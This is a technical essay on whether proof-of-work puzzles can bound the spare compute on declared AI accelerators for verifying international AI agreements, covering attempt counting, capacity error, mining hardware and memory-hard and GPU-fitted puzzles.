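# Using Proof of Work to Bound the Spare Compute of Declared AI Hardware

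## Work proofs and the claim they are meant to support

A proof of work, or work proof, is a short answer to a puzzle. Anyone can check it almost at once, but nobody is likely to find it without doing a known average amount of computation. The inventors wanted to curb junk email, and Bitcoin made the idea famous. A newer proposal would use work proofs to help verify agreements that limit AI development. The owner of a data centre would send an inspector a steady stream of them to show that its chips are busy with something harmless. The inspector would then infer that the chips cannot be busy with something forbidden, and this inference is the difficult step.

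Under such an agreement, the prover operates the hardware and wants to show that it complies, and the verifier checks the prover's claims without trusting them. The prover may be a company under its own government's rules, or a state that has signed a treaty with a rival. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring large training runs, assumed a prover that might gain from breaking the rules but would do so only if it could still look compliant.

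The agreement limits some kind of AI work, often by capping the amount of computation, which is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the example of a US executive order that for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. So that the verifier can check the limit, the prover reports its accelerators, the chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The verifier then has to rule out a hidden training run on this declared hardware.

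Diplomacy is still a long way from this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither side has explained how this will work. Researchers in both countries are working on the next step. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". They list proofs as one of three ways to check such claims, along with oversight and special infrastructure.

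A prover's claim that it trained a certain model last week is much easier to check than a claim that nothing else ran on its chips. For the first claim, the prover can hand over the training records and the verifier can rerun a sample of the work. Matching results largely settle the question. No comparable record can show that nothing else ran, so the verifier has to cover every chip and every hour, because a hidden run could fit into whatever chip time the evidence leaves out.

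Shavit proposed showing that a forbidden run did not happen partly by showing which other runs did. If known work fills all the available time, no time remains for unknown work. The verifier therefore confirms as much permitted work as possible and subtracts it from the hardware's total capacity. For example, 100 chips running for 24 hours have a capacity of 2,400 chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm 2,300 chip-hours of permitted work, at most 100 chip-hours of spare compute remain. This result is only as accurate as the figures for capacity and confirmed work. If the true capacity is 5 per cent higher than the verifier believes, the remainder is 220 chip-hours, more than twice the verifier's figure.

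### The hash puzzle

The simplest work proof relies on a hash function, a program that turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits. The output looks random, and changing one character of the text scrambles all of it. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a desired output to a text that produces it. The best-known hash function is SHA-256, which Bitcoin uses.

*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026) describes the puzzle as an exchange between a prover and a verifier. The verifier picks a random string, called the challenge, and sends it to the prover. The prover appends a guess to the challenge and hashes the result. If the output starts with a number of zeros agreed beforehand, the guess is a solution and the prover sends it back. Otherwise, the prover tries another guess. The verifier checks a solution by hashing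 the challenge and the guess once and counting the leading zeros.

Each guess has a 1 in 2ᵗ chance of producing *t* leading zeros, so the search takes 2ᵗ guesses on average while the check still takes one, as the explainer *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) points out. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, so the verifier can make the puzzle as hard as it likes without making the check any harder.

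With a target of ten zeros, one guess in 1,024 succeeds on average. A chip whose puzzle rate (the number of guesses it can make per second) is 1,024 will therefore find about one solution a second. Any single search depends a lot on luck. The chance of finding a solution within the first 100 guesses is about 9 per cent, and the chance of having none after 1,024 guesses is still 37 per cent. One solution is therefore weak evidence of how much work a prover did. A hundred solutions to separate challenges are much stronger evidence, because they take 102,400 guesses on average and the actual number typically differs from that by about 10 per cent. The same reasoning applies to real puzzles, which would require many more zeros.

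The challenge has to be new each time, or a prover could compute solutions in advance, store them, and release them while its chips were doing something else. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes the same problem in email, where an attacker could take a year to prepare tokens that are all valid on the same day. A new challenge from the verifier prevents this. Where the verifier cannot send one, Back suggested including a public value that nobody can predict, such as the current week's winning lottery numbers, which limits the head start to the time between draws. He also had the receiving server keep a list of used tokens so that nobody could use the same one twice.

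Jakobsson and Juels (1999) defined this formally in *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*. Their definition measures the prover's work from when the verifier sends its first message until the last message arrives. A work proof is (*w*, *p*)-hard if a prover that performs at most *w* steps of computation in that interval passes with probability at most *p*, apart from a negligible term that depends on how much the prover could compute and store beforehand. In the toy puzzle, a prover that makes *w* guesses finds a solution with probability at most *w*/1,024.

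Two work proofs are independent if a prover cannot save effort by solving them together. A verifier that adds up proofs needs this property, since otherwise a thousand proofs might represent much less than a thousand times the work of one.

The definition gives a lower bound on work. A prover who passes has very probably done at least a specified amount since the clock started, but the definition has no term for anything else the prover computed in that time.

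### From junk mail to AI agreements

The inventors of proof of work needed only a lower bound on the computation someone had done. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that an email sender should have to compute a moderately hard function of each message. This would take perhaps ten seconds, while the recipient could check the result in a hundredth of a second. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but a bulk mailer would need a prohibitive amount of computation. One of their candidate functions takes 2ᵏ tries on average, and they thought *k* = 10 a reasonable choice, which gives 1,024 tries, as in the toy puzzle.

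Back invented Hashcash in 1997 without knowing of Dwork and Naor's work, and used the plain search for a hash with leading zeros. Some of Dwork and Naor's functions have a trapdoor, a secret shortcut that lets an authority issue postage with little computation. Hashcash has no trapdoor, which matters more for treaties than it did for email. Neither side can make a token with less computation than the other, and any third party can check one. Bitcoin later adopted the method to decide which new blocks of transactions its network accepts.

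In these uses, such as a mail server checking a sender's token, it doesn't matter what else the computer is doing. Jakobsson and Juels describe two lesser-known applications that are closer to the AI case. Franklin and Malkhi proposed that website owners prove their visitor numbers to an auditor by collecting a work proof from every visitor. This works only if the visitors together have far more computing power than the owner, who could otherwise fake the visits, so the auditor must already know something about how much compute the owner has. Cai and colleagues proposed puzzles as "uncheatable benchmarks" to stop vendors from exaggerating the speed of their machines. An AI verifier worries instead that the machine is faster than the prover admits, and a benchmark of this kind offers no protection against a prover that deliberately runs it slowly.

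The suggestion to use work proofs in AI agreements comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The paper is largely a catalogue of verification tools, each with a rough feasibility rating and a guess at its development time, and it assumes that the cheaters are well-resourced states. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote both the paper and a *Summary* of it. The *Summary* illustrates the practical problem with a state that insists "I'm only using these chips for inference", meaning that it runs finished models and trains no new ones. Other states need some way to check this claim.

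Scher and Thiergart's catalogue includes work proofs as a way to check non-AI uses of AI chips, such as cryptocurrency mining. Miners produce these proofs anyway, so a verifier could use them to confirm that chips declared as mining really are mining. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this check "High", with less than a year of development. A second entry extends the method to "other common uses of AI compute". They rate that one "Medium", with two to six years of development, and regard re-execution (running part of a declared workload again to see whether it gives the recorded result) as an early version of it. The catalogue also includes compute accounting, adding up all verified uses of compute and comparing the sum with total capacity.

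On its own, the mining entry supports the positive claim that these chips did this work. Scher and Thiergart distinguish this affirmative evidence from negative evidence, such as a limit on the bandwidth between groups of chips, which keeps the groups from joining in one large training run whatever each is computing. Work proofs begin to bear on a negative claim only once a verifier enters them in the accounts and subtracts the proven work from the chips' total capacity. Scher and Thiergart call that last step "often a non-trivial argument", and more so when the evidence is affirmative.

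A prover that only wants to show that its chips are not training a model can cut the power, an option that the same catalogue also rates "High". Using electricity on hashing to show the same thing seems wasteful unless the prover wanted to mine anyway. The approach is more attractive with useful-work proofs, which a machine produces as a by-product of a computation that someone may want for its own sake.

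### Three claims

A verifier that receives a stream of valid proofs might conclude any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. The work claim: someone did at least this much work in this period.
2. The capacity claim: the declared accelerators did the work, and they had no room for more.
3. The compliance claim: the prover did nothing forbidden, on any hardware, anywhere.

The hash puzzle supports the work claim directly, as long as the hash function has no hidden weakness and the challenges are new. This support is useful because a power meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran. Kimpson and colleagues, who studied how much hidden computation a meter can rule out, therefore had to assume that it did. They leave confirmation to other methods, including useful-work proofs, and say that such proofs provide lower bounds on the declared work only.

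The capacity claim depends on two more facts. One is hardware binding, meaning evidence that a proof came from a particular declared chip. A solution to a hash puzzle does not show which machine produced it. The other is a reliable upper limit on how many guesses each chip can make per second. Suppose a solution takes 1,024 guesses on average, and the verifier believes that each of 100 declared chips can make at most 1,024 guesses a second. If the verifier receives 100 solutions a second, the chips appear to be fully occupied. But if each chip can actually make 2,048 guesses a second, they could produce the same solutions in half their time and have the other half free for other work.

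Other researchers try to support the capacity claim by quite different means. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) want the prover to be able to show that no undeclared workloads ran on a cluster. They would tap every data line in and out of the cluster and record a hash of all the traffic, using the hash as a fingerprint rather than a puzzle. The taps are meant to stop the results of a covert workload from leaving the cluster unnoticed, and the researchers acknowledge that this does not directly prevent the workload from running.

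Cankaya and colleagues also set aside two questions on which the compliance claim depends. The first is whether the declared work was allowed, since a data centre can be fully occupied with forbidden work. The second concerns undeclared hardware, about which a proof from a declared chip gives no information. There could be a large amount of it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) draw on figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed a further 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the amount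 of compute needed for a violation shrinks, because a small site looks much like any other building.

The capacity claim can still be useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a case where the large clusters are known and monitored while a violator keeps a few small secret ones. The violator might do its restricted research in secret but would want the monitored clusters for the heavy training, because most of the compute is there. If the verifier could establish that those clusters had no spare compute, the violator would have to pass off its training run as permitted work or use only its small secret clusters.

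## Theory: from a stream of proofs to a limit on spare compute

The verifier estimates how many attempts (guesses at the puzzle) the prover made to produce the proofs it sent. It then subtracts this number from the attempts that the prover's hardware could have made in the same time. Cryptocurrency researchers have worked out the estimate in detail because they use it to measure miners' computing power. The subtraction also requires an estimate of the hardware's capacity, which the verifier cannot get from the proofs, and most of the uncertainty comes from this estimate.

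### Counting attempts

Suppose that a proof takes *D* attempts on average. A prover that returns *k* proofs has then made about *kD* attempts, which is the proven work *W*. The number of attempts in a single search has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. For *k* independent searches, the standard deviation of the total is only *D*√*k*, so the relative error in *W* is 1/√*k*. A hundred proofs therefore give an error of 10 per cent, as in the toy puzzle, and 10,000 proofs give 1 per cent.

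Bowden, Keeler and colleagues (2018), in *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain*, estimated the puzzle rate of the whole Bitcoin network this way. Nobody can measure that rate directly, because the machines belong to miners around the world, but each new block of transactions contains one work proof of publicly known difficulty. They multiplied the number of blocks by the average number of hashes per block and divided by the time the blocks took. By the 1/√*k* rule, the random error is about 2 per cent for a two-week stretch of 2,016 blocks and about 8 per cent for a single day of 144 blocks. A longer window is more precise but hides short-term changes. Observers of Bitcoin cannot avoid this trade-off, because the network aims for one block every ten minutes. An AI verifier can avoid it by setting easier puzzles and collecting more proofs.

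Bowden and colleagues also found that blocks do not arrive at a constant average rate. Over Bitcoin's history they came at 6.4 an hour instead of the intended six. They attribute this mainly to miners adding machines faster than the network adjusted the difficulty. A verifier can still estimate the total work, but the total gives only the average rate over the window measured. The timestamps miners write into blocks are also unreliable. Of 500,000 blocks, 13,618 had a timestamp earlier than the previous block's. A verifier should therefore time the proofs with its own clock.

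*Estimation of Miner Hash Rates and Consensus on Blockchains* (Ozisik, Bissias and Levine, 2017) estimates the hash rate of individual miners. It proposes that each miner regularly publish a status report containing the input that gave its lowest hash since the last report. If hashes are spread evenly between 0 and *S*, the lowest of *n* hashes is about *S*/*n* on average, so dividing *S* by the average of these lowest hashes gives an estimate of the number of hashes per report. In one simulation with ten miners, a 5,000-second window contained about eight blocks but about 320 reports from each miner that sent them. The expected error is about one over the square root of the number of proofs, or about 35 per cent for eight proofs and under 6 per cent for 320, and the error in the simulation fell rapidly as more miners began to report.

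They wanted to protect merchants from a miner who secretly builds a rival version of the transaction record. But if a miner puts two thirds of its power into visible mining and never reveals the rest, they write, "our techniques would certainly fail to detect this attacker". Their estimates measure the work that miners show, but an AI verifier also has to know how much work the prover could have done.

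### The subtraction

Let *C*<sub>D</sub> be the number of attempts that the declared hardware could make in the period, and *C*<sub>U</sub> the number that the undeclared hardware could make. Suppose the declared chips actually made *a*<sub>D</sub> attempts and the undeclared machines *a*<sub>U</sub>. The verifier knows only the sum, *W* = *a*<sub>D</sub> + *a*<sub>U</sub>. The declared chips have *C*<sub>D</sub> − *a*<sub>D</sub> left over and the undeclared machines have *C*<sub>U</sub> − *a*<sub>U</sub>. Adding these gives the bound:

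spare compute anywhere ≤ *C*<sub>D</sub> + *C*<sub>U</sub> − *W*

The verifier can bound the total spare compute without knowing which machines made the proofs, because the unknown split cancels out. The split still matters for the declared chips alone, because their spare compute is *C*<sub>D</sub> − *W* + *a*<sub>U</sub> and the verifier cannot see *a*<sub>U</sub>. Hardware binding solves this by showing that undeclared machines made none of the proofs, so *a*<sub>U</sub> is zero and the declared chips' spare compute is at most *C*<sub>D</sub> − *W*.

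For example, if declared hardware has a capacity of 100,000 units, undeclared hardware has 10,000, and proven work is 98,000, then at most 12,000 units are spare in total. With hardware binding, the verifier knows that at most 2,000 of these are on the declared chips, whereas without it all 12,000 could be.

Binding of this kind is still mostly a proposal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates that a chip's security features would issue for each workload. These depend on tamper-evident hardware, and a malicious processor elsewhere in the server might still send the chip instructions that nobody logs. An outside sensor might help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used a current-sensing coil to distinguish training from declared idling and inference on a GPU, but did not test this on puzzles.

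A weaker kind of binding identifies only the model of chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the tiny rounding differences between GPU models as a fingerprint. Two GPUs of the same model give the same fingerprint, and the paper does not regard the method as a secure binding. The method could still be useful, because the model of chip matters more to the bound than one might expect.

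### Which undeclared machines matter

Suppose a prover has 100 declared chips and 10 undeclared chips of the same model, and the verifier expects as many proofs as 100 chips can make. If the declared chips make all the proofs, the 10 undeclared chips are free for other work. If the undeclared chips make a tenth of the proofs, 10 declared chips are free instead. Either way the prover has 10 free chips, so making proofs on undeclared chips of the same model doesn't increase its spare compute. Where the free chips are may still matter, since chips in a large declared cluster have fast connections to one another and hidden ones may not.

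Suppose instead that the undeclared machines can only solve puzzles, at the combined rate of 10 chips. If they stand idle, the prover has no spare compute for AI, but if they make a tenth of the proofs, they free 10 declared chips. The bound covers this case as long as *C*<sub>U</sub> includes the puzzle-only machines, but a verifier that searched only for AI chips would leave them out. The cheaper such machines are for a given puzzle rate, the less a verifier can infer about the accelerators from the proofs.

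A reliable fingerprint of the chip model would rule out these machines, but not undeclared GPUs of the declared model. Monfared and colleagues accept that a prover might pass its puzzles to identical GPUs elsewhere. That is reasonable if the goal is to limit total spare compute, but not if the goal is to show that the declared chips themselves were busy.

The verifier also has to convert units, because the bound is in attempts and agreements limit FLOP. If all the machines are of one type, this is easy, because a twentieth of the possible attempts corresponds to a twentieth of the machine time. With a mixture of machines, the verifier has to work out how much AI computation each type could do in the time it takes to make one attempt, and use the highest figure. An accelerator that is good at training but poor at the puzzle adds little to *C*<sub>U</sub> and could add a lot to a hidden run,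 so the verifier would have to count such hardware separately.

Even on one type of chip, hidden work can exceed the share of time left free, because some number formats run faster than others. Kimpson and colleagues include this in their limit on hidden work. If declared work fills a fraction *h* of the machine's time, hidden work is at most 1 − *h* multiplied by the speed advantage of its number format. On NVIDIA's A100, the published peak is 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If 5 per cent of the chip's time is free, it could therefore do hidden 8-bit work equal to 10 per cent of its 16-bit capacity.

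The subtraction also treats each chip as a single pool of capacity, as if a chip working on the puzzle could do nothing else at the same time. A GPU contains several kinds of arithmetic unit, and a puzzle that uses only some of them might leave the others free for other work. Finding out whether a puzzle can keep the whole chip busy requires experiments.

### A cluster of 100,000 chips

A declared cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (about that of an NVIDIA H100), could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at peak. Real training runs do not reach the peak, and at an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent the total is 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If proofs account for 95 per cent of the cluster's time, the remaining 5 per cent is enough for 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. If they account for 99 per cent, the remainder is enough for 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

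That smaller figure is about the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art when it was released. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²² FLOP, and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

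Other proposals are much less strict. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that four specify thresholds, with outright bans on training starting at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The former US reporting rule applied above 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares these thresholds with the example cluster, assuming that a hidden run uses the whole gap at 40 per cent utilisation.

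| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Share of the cluster's 90-day output | Time to reach it with a 5% gap | Time to reach it with a 1% gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Start of monitoring in the draft treaty | 0.003% | 1.4 hours | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the draft treaty | 0.32% | 6 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; ban in one proposal | 3.2% | 58 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁶ | Former US reporting rule | 32% | 1.6 years | 7.9 years |
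| 10²⁷ | Ban in two proposals | 320% | 16 years | 79 years |

Whether a 5 per cent gap is acceptable therefore depends almost entirely on the agreement. A much larger gap would do little harm under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, but under a ban at 10²⁴, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of the cluster's time to rule out a violation within 90 days. A training run can also last longer than one reporting period, so a gap that is safe for 90 days may be unsafe for a year.

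Some proposals limit speed as well as total computation. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that would ban clusters above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second and regulate those above 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸. The example cluster has a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Five per cent of that is 5 × 10¹⁸, which is below both thresholds for a ban but above both for regulation.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that proofs should account for more than 95 per cent of computation. A developer might already keep about 5 per cent of its compute in secret data centres, so hiding a similar amount on declared chips would gain it little. (The essay uses "proof of work" loosely, to mean rerunning declared work and estimating how much compute it needed.) The target makes sense if undeclared hardware is about 5 per cent of the total. If the share is smaller, a 5 per cent gap on the declared chips becomes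 the larger problem, and the table shows that either source of hidden compute could be too much under a strict treaty.

### Random error and capacity error

The verifier can make the random error almost as small as it likes by collecting more proofs. With 90,000 proofs, one standard error is a third of a per cent, and three standard errors are 1 per cent. In the example cluster, the 100,000 chips together would need to produce one proof every 86 seconds. Ozisik and colleagues derived a limit on this kind of error that is guaranteed but looser than the usual approximation. Under their formula, with 90,000 status reports, the chance of overestimating the work by 1 per cent or more is at most about 1.2 per cent.

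In practice the verifier would want somewhat more proofs than this. If it required 90,000 from chips that produce 90,000 on average, an honest prover would fail about half the time. With a pass mark of 89,100, an honest prover would fail only about once in 700 periods. But a prover's chance of passing would become that small only if it did 2 per cent less work than expected. Reducing that 2 per cent to 1 per cent takes four times as many proofs, or 360,000.

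The total also doesn't show how the spare time is distributed. One per cent of 90 days could mean 1,000 idle chips throughout, or the whole cluster idle for about 22 hours. To exclude the second case, the verifier can apply the same test to every hour, which takes 90,000 proofs an hour, or 25 a second. With hardware binding, it can also test each chip separately over the 90 days, which would take nine billion proofs, or nearly 1,200 a second. An ordinary computer could check hash proofs at that rate.

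This works only if the verifier has the right figure for capacity. It calculates *C*<sub>D</sub> by multiplying the number of chips by the puzzle rate of each chip and the length of the period. If the chips are 20 per cent faster at the puzzle than the verifier assumes, they can produce the full quota of proofs in 1/1.2, or five sixths, of the time. One sixth of the cluster's capacity is then free, even though the verifier calculates no gap. In the example, this is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times what a visible 5 per cent gap would leave.

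If the true puzzle rate is *s* times the assumed one, a prover that just meets the quota has a fraction 1 − 1/*s* of its capacity free. For example, if the true rate is 5 per cent higher than assumed, 4.8 per cent of capacity is free. A faster program or a higher clock speed than the verifier expected could cause such an error. Collecting nine million proofs instead of 90,000 would cut the random error by a factor of ten but would not change the 4.8 per cent.

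To be safe, the verifier could assume the highest puzzle rate that seems possible. If this is 20 per cent above what the chips can really do, an honest prover that spends every second on puzzles will appear to have a sixth of its capacity spare. The verifier then has to tolerate that gap or accuse an honest party. Uncertainty about the puzzle rate therefore creates roughly as much uncertainty about spare compute. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the example cluster in 90 days, the verifier would need to know the rate to within about 0.3 per cent, even if it knew everything else perfectly.

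Ordinary downtime has a similar effect. If faults and maintenance stop the chips for 3 per cent of the time, the verifier has to confirm those stoppages in some other way or count the lost time as spare compute.

The same division between random error and capacity error appears in the work on power meters. Kimpson and colleagues set the meter's noise to zero because noise averages out if the verifier watches for long enough. But the energy used per operation also varies. In their measurements on an A100, 16-bit work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. Longer observation does not narrow that range. In the worst case, the verifier could not use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's nominal capacity. Further restrictions, such as rerunning the declared work under known conditions, reduced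 this to 0.059 times. The improvement came from better knowledge of the machine, and I expect the same for work proofs.

### Continuous proofs and occasional challenges

The bound holds only if the proofs use up the chip's capacity. A verifier could instead send occasional challenges and check that the chip answers quickly. This takes far less compute, but quick answers don't establish a limit on spare compute.

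Suppose a challenge occupies a chip for one second and arrives about once a minute. The answers prove work for one second in sixty, or 1.7 per cent of capacity, so the bound leaves the other 98.3 per cent unaccounted for. The answers also show that the prover can run the puzzle on the chip at short notice, so any other work on the chip must be able to pause or share the hardware. The chip could still do other work between challenges. The verifier also needs an upper limit on the chip's puzzle rate, and quick answers give only a lower limit.

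Monfared and colleagues tried both approaches on GPUs. In the continuous version, the verifier sends a new puzzle every round and accepts the result if the average answer time stays below a limit. In the occasional version, the chip stores a large block of random data in its memory, and the verifier asks at random moments for a hash that depends on this data. If the answer is slow, the data was probably no longer in the chip's own memory. They designed the occasional version to let the chip keep doing other work, and it hardly slowed a language model running on the same GPU, while the continuous puzzles slowed it noticeably. This small slowdown should concern a verifier trying to limit spare compute, because the test would also barely slow a forbidden workload.

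Occasional challenges can occupy memory continuously even though they use the arithmetic units only briefly. The prover doesn't know when the next challenge will come, so it has to keep the data in memory the whole time and can't use that memory for anything else. This limits which models could run alongside the challenges, but it doesn't directly limit FLOP.

*Notes on Software-Based Compute-Usage Verification*, an informal research note, describes a scheme for showing that a machine is doing nothing except answering a verifier's challenges. The verifier sends a short random string, and the prover expands it by a slow calculation until it fills 99 per cent of memory. The verifier then sends one short challenge after another, each of which requires a pass through the whole expanded string. Recalculating the string every time would take too long, so the prover has to keep it. If each answer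 takes as long as the interval between challenges, the prover has no time for other work. This again relies on an assumption about speed, because a prover that can answer in half the interval has the other half free.

The note also tries to define what a verifier should want from such a scheme. If the prover performs any computation other than the assigned one or those in an agreed harmless class, the verifier should catch it with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Jakobsson and Juels's definition of a work proof does not cover these other computations. The note's author finds the new definition too strict because running a language model, for instance, also produces the values in its middle layers, and there seems to be little harm in the prover learning those. But the author has no better definition, thinks the note probably contains major errors, and has not checked whether the scheme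 would work on an H100. The subtraction currently has a clearer meaning than this more ambitious guarantee, though it depends on more facts about the hardware.

### What the bound assumes

The limit on spare compute holds only if all of the following are true:

1. A proof really costs about *D* attempts on average, and the prover cannot save work by solving many puzzles together.
2. The challenges are new and unpredictable, the verifier times them with its own clock, and no proof counts twice.
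3. The verifier collects enough proofs, over short enough windows, to make the random error small compared with the gap that matters under the agreement.
4. *C*<sub>D</sub> is a true upper limit. This requires a correct count of the declared chips and a puzzle rate that none of them can exceed.
5. The verifier has a reliable upper limit on *C*<sub>U</sub>, including machines that can only solve puzzles. For a claim about the declared chips alone, hardware binding can take the place of this limit.
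6. A chip that is working on the puzzle at its full rate cannot do other useful work at the same time.
7. When the verifier converts spare attempts into FLOP, it allows for the fastest number format and the type of machine best suited to hidden work.
8. The agreement permits the proven work itself. This is obvious for a plain hash puzzle, but a useful-work proof could be the by-product of a forbidden training run.

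## Theory: how cheaply a valid proof can be made

To limit spare compute, the verifier has to know the minimum computing resources anyone would need to make a valid proof, which may be far below the usual amount. A faster program can lower this minimum on the declared chips, and a special-purpose chip can lower it on undeclared hardware. A better algorithm can lower it on both.

### SHA-256 on GPUs and on mining machines

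Guessing a password from its hash is almost the same task as solving a hash puzzle, so we can use password researchers' measurements of how fast GPUs compute SHA-256. Specops' *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?* (March 2026) gives 15.1 billion hashes a second for NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre GPU common in AI clusters. Bitdeer (2026) lists its latest Bitcoin mining machine, the A4 Ultra Hydro, at 886 trillion attempts a second. Each Bitcoin attempt takes two hashes, so the GPU figures in the table are half the measured rates, which makes them roughly comparable.

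| Machine | Type | Bitcoin attempts per second | Relative to the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | Data-centre GPU | 7.5 billion | 1 |
| AMD MI300X | Data-centre GPU | 12.3 billion | 1.6 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | Gaming GPU | 13.8 billion | 1.8 |
| Bitdeer A4 Ultra Hydro | Mining machine | 886,000 billion | 117,000 |

At these rates, a cluster of 100,000 H200s would make about 755 trillion attempts a second, fewer than one A4 Ultra Hydro makes. That one machine, which draws 8.4 kilowatts, could therefore supply every proof the verifier expected from the whole cluster, whose GPUs would draw about 70 megawatts at their rated 700 watts each. Without hardware binding, a full quota of SHA-256 proofs gives almost no evidence of what the GPUs were doing.

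The gap is so large because mining chips contain little except circuits for SHA-256, while AI chips devote most of their circuitry to multiplying matrices. SHA-256 consists of simple operations on 32-bit integers, and the numbers in those matrices have far fewer bits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, the H200 has only half as many 32-bit integer units as 32-bit floating-point units. Even a gaming card computes hashes faster than the H200.

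A verifier could choose a different hash function, for which no mining machine exists yet. That would work until someone designed a chip for it, and the first such chip might be good enough. Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* reports that the first Bitcoin mining chip, from 2013, used 6,000 joules per trillion attempts. An H200 at its rated power uses about 93,000, so that first chip was about 15 times as efficient as a GPU from a decade later. Bitdeer's machine uses 9.45 joules. Most of the improvement since 2013 came from better manufacturing, because the basic design of mining chips has hardly changed since 2014.

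The GPU figures are also limited because they show only what one program, the password-recovery tool Hashcat, achieves on each chip, and the verifier needs to know the most that any program could achieve. The MI300X was slower than the gaming card, which Tom's Hardware attributes to NVIDIA-specific tuning in Hashcat, because the AMD chip has more integer throughput on paper. A better program would probably make the MI300X faster.

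### Puzzles that need a lot of memory

Designers of password systems had a similar problem with special hardware and responded with memory-hard functions. With these functions, checking each password guess requires filling a large block of memory and reading it back in an unpredictable order. A chip designer can fit thousands of small hash circuits on one chip, but the memory for thousands of simultaneous guesses costs the designer about as much as it costs anyone else, so a special chip gives less of an advantage.

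Argon2 is the best-known function of this kind and won an international password-hashing competition in 2015. CyberInsider reports that in tests by Specops, a machine with eight RTX 5090 cards computed 221 billion SHA-256 hashes a second but only about 490 with Argon2id, the recommended variant. A single AMD server processor computed Argon2id hashes at about the same rate.

This is a good result for password storage, but for an AI verifier it mostly replaces one problem with another. If one ordinary server processor can make as many proofs as eight GPUs, the verifier has to count ordinary servers as undeclared hardware. These servers are very common, and an AI agreement is unlikely to require their owners to report them. The ratio depends on how much memory each guess requires, and data-centre GPUs might do better than gaming cards because they have more and faster memory. The verifier would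 have to measure the ratio for its own settings.

Checking also becomes slower, because the verifier has to compute the function once for each proof. At 490 checks a second, though, three server processors could keep up even if the verifier tested every chip in the example cluster separately.

### Puzzles fitted to GPUs

ProgPoW was an attempt to design a puzzle for which the best machine would be a GPU. A semi-anonymous group called IfDefElse proposed it in 2018 for Ethereum, then the largest cryptocurrency mined mostly on GPUs. The puzzle runs a random sequence of instructions, which changes every few minutes, and uses memory heavily. A chip that solves it has to be programmable and have fast memory, which makes it nearly a GPU.

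Ethereum's *EIP 1057*, the formal proposal, describes the puzzle as using "almost all parts of commodity GPUs". The puzzle's designers estimated that a custom chip would be only 1.1 to 1.2 times as efficient as a GPU, compared with about 2 times for Ethash, the memory-heavy puzzle that Ethereum used at the time. If these estimates are right, custom chips are a minor concern. With an advantage of 1.2, freeing 1,000 GPUs for hidden work would take over 800 custom chips, whereas with SHA-256 it takes a small fraction of one mining machine.

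The estimate was never tested on a commercial chip. Ethereum did not adopt ProgPoW and stopped mining altogether in 2022. *ECIP 1070* (Khoury, 2019), which proposed using ProgPoW on the related network Ethereum Classic, was rejected. A participant in the forum thread *ProgPoW Audit Delay Issue* pointed out that nobody would know how much power such a chip needed without building a prototype. Jameson (2020), who worked on Ethereum, explains that ProgPoW's designers wanted to make a specialized chip too expensive to be worth producing, and did not expect to make one impossible. A state that wants to hide a training run might build such a chip even if it would be unprofitable to sell.

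ProgPoW also had a shortcut that its designers had missed. The forum thread *EIP-ProgPoW* records that it was found and fixed while the proposal was still under review. One participant calculated, without much confidence, that a miner making about 2⁴⁵ (35 trillion) attempts a second could have exploited the original version. Bitdeer's machine makes about 25 times as many attempts a second, but with a different hash function.

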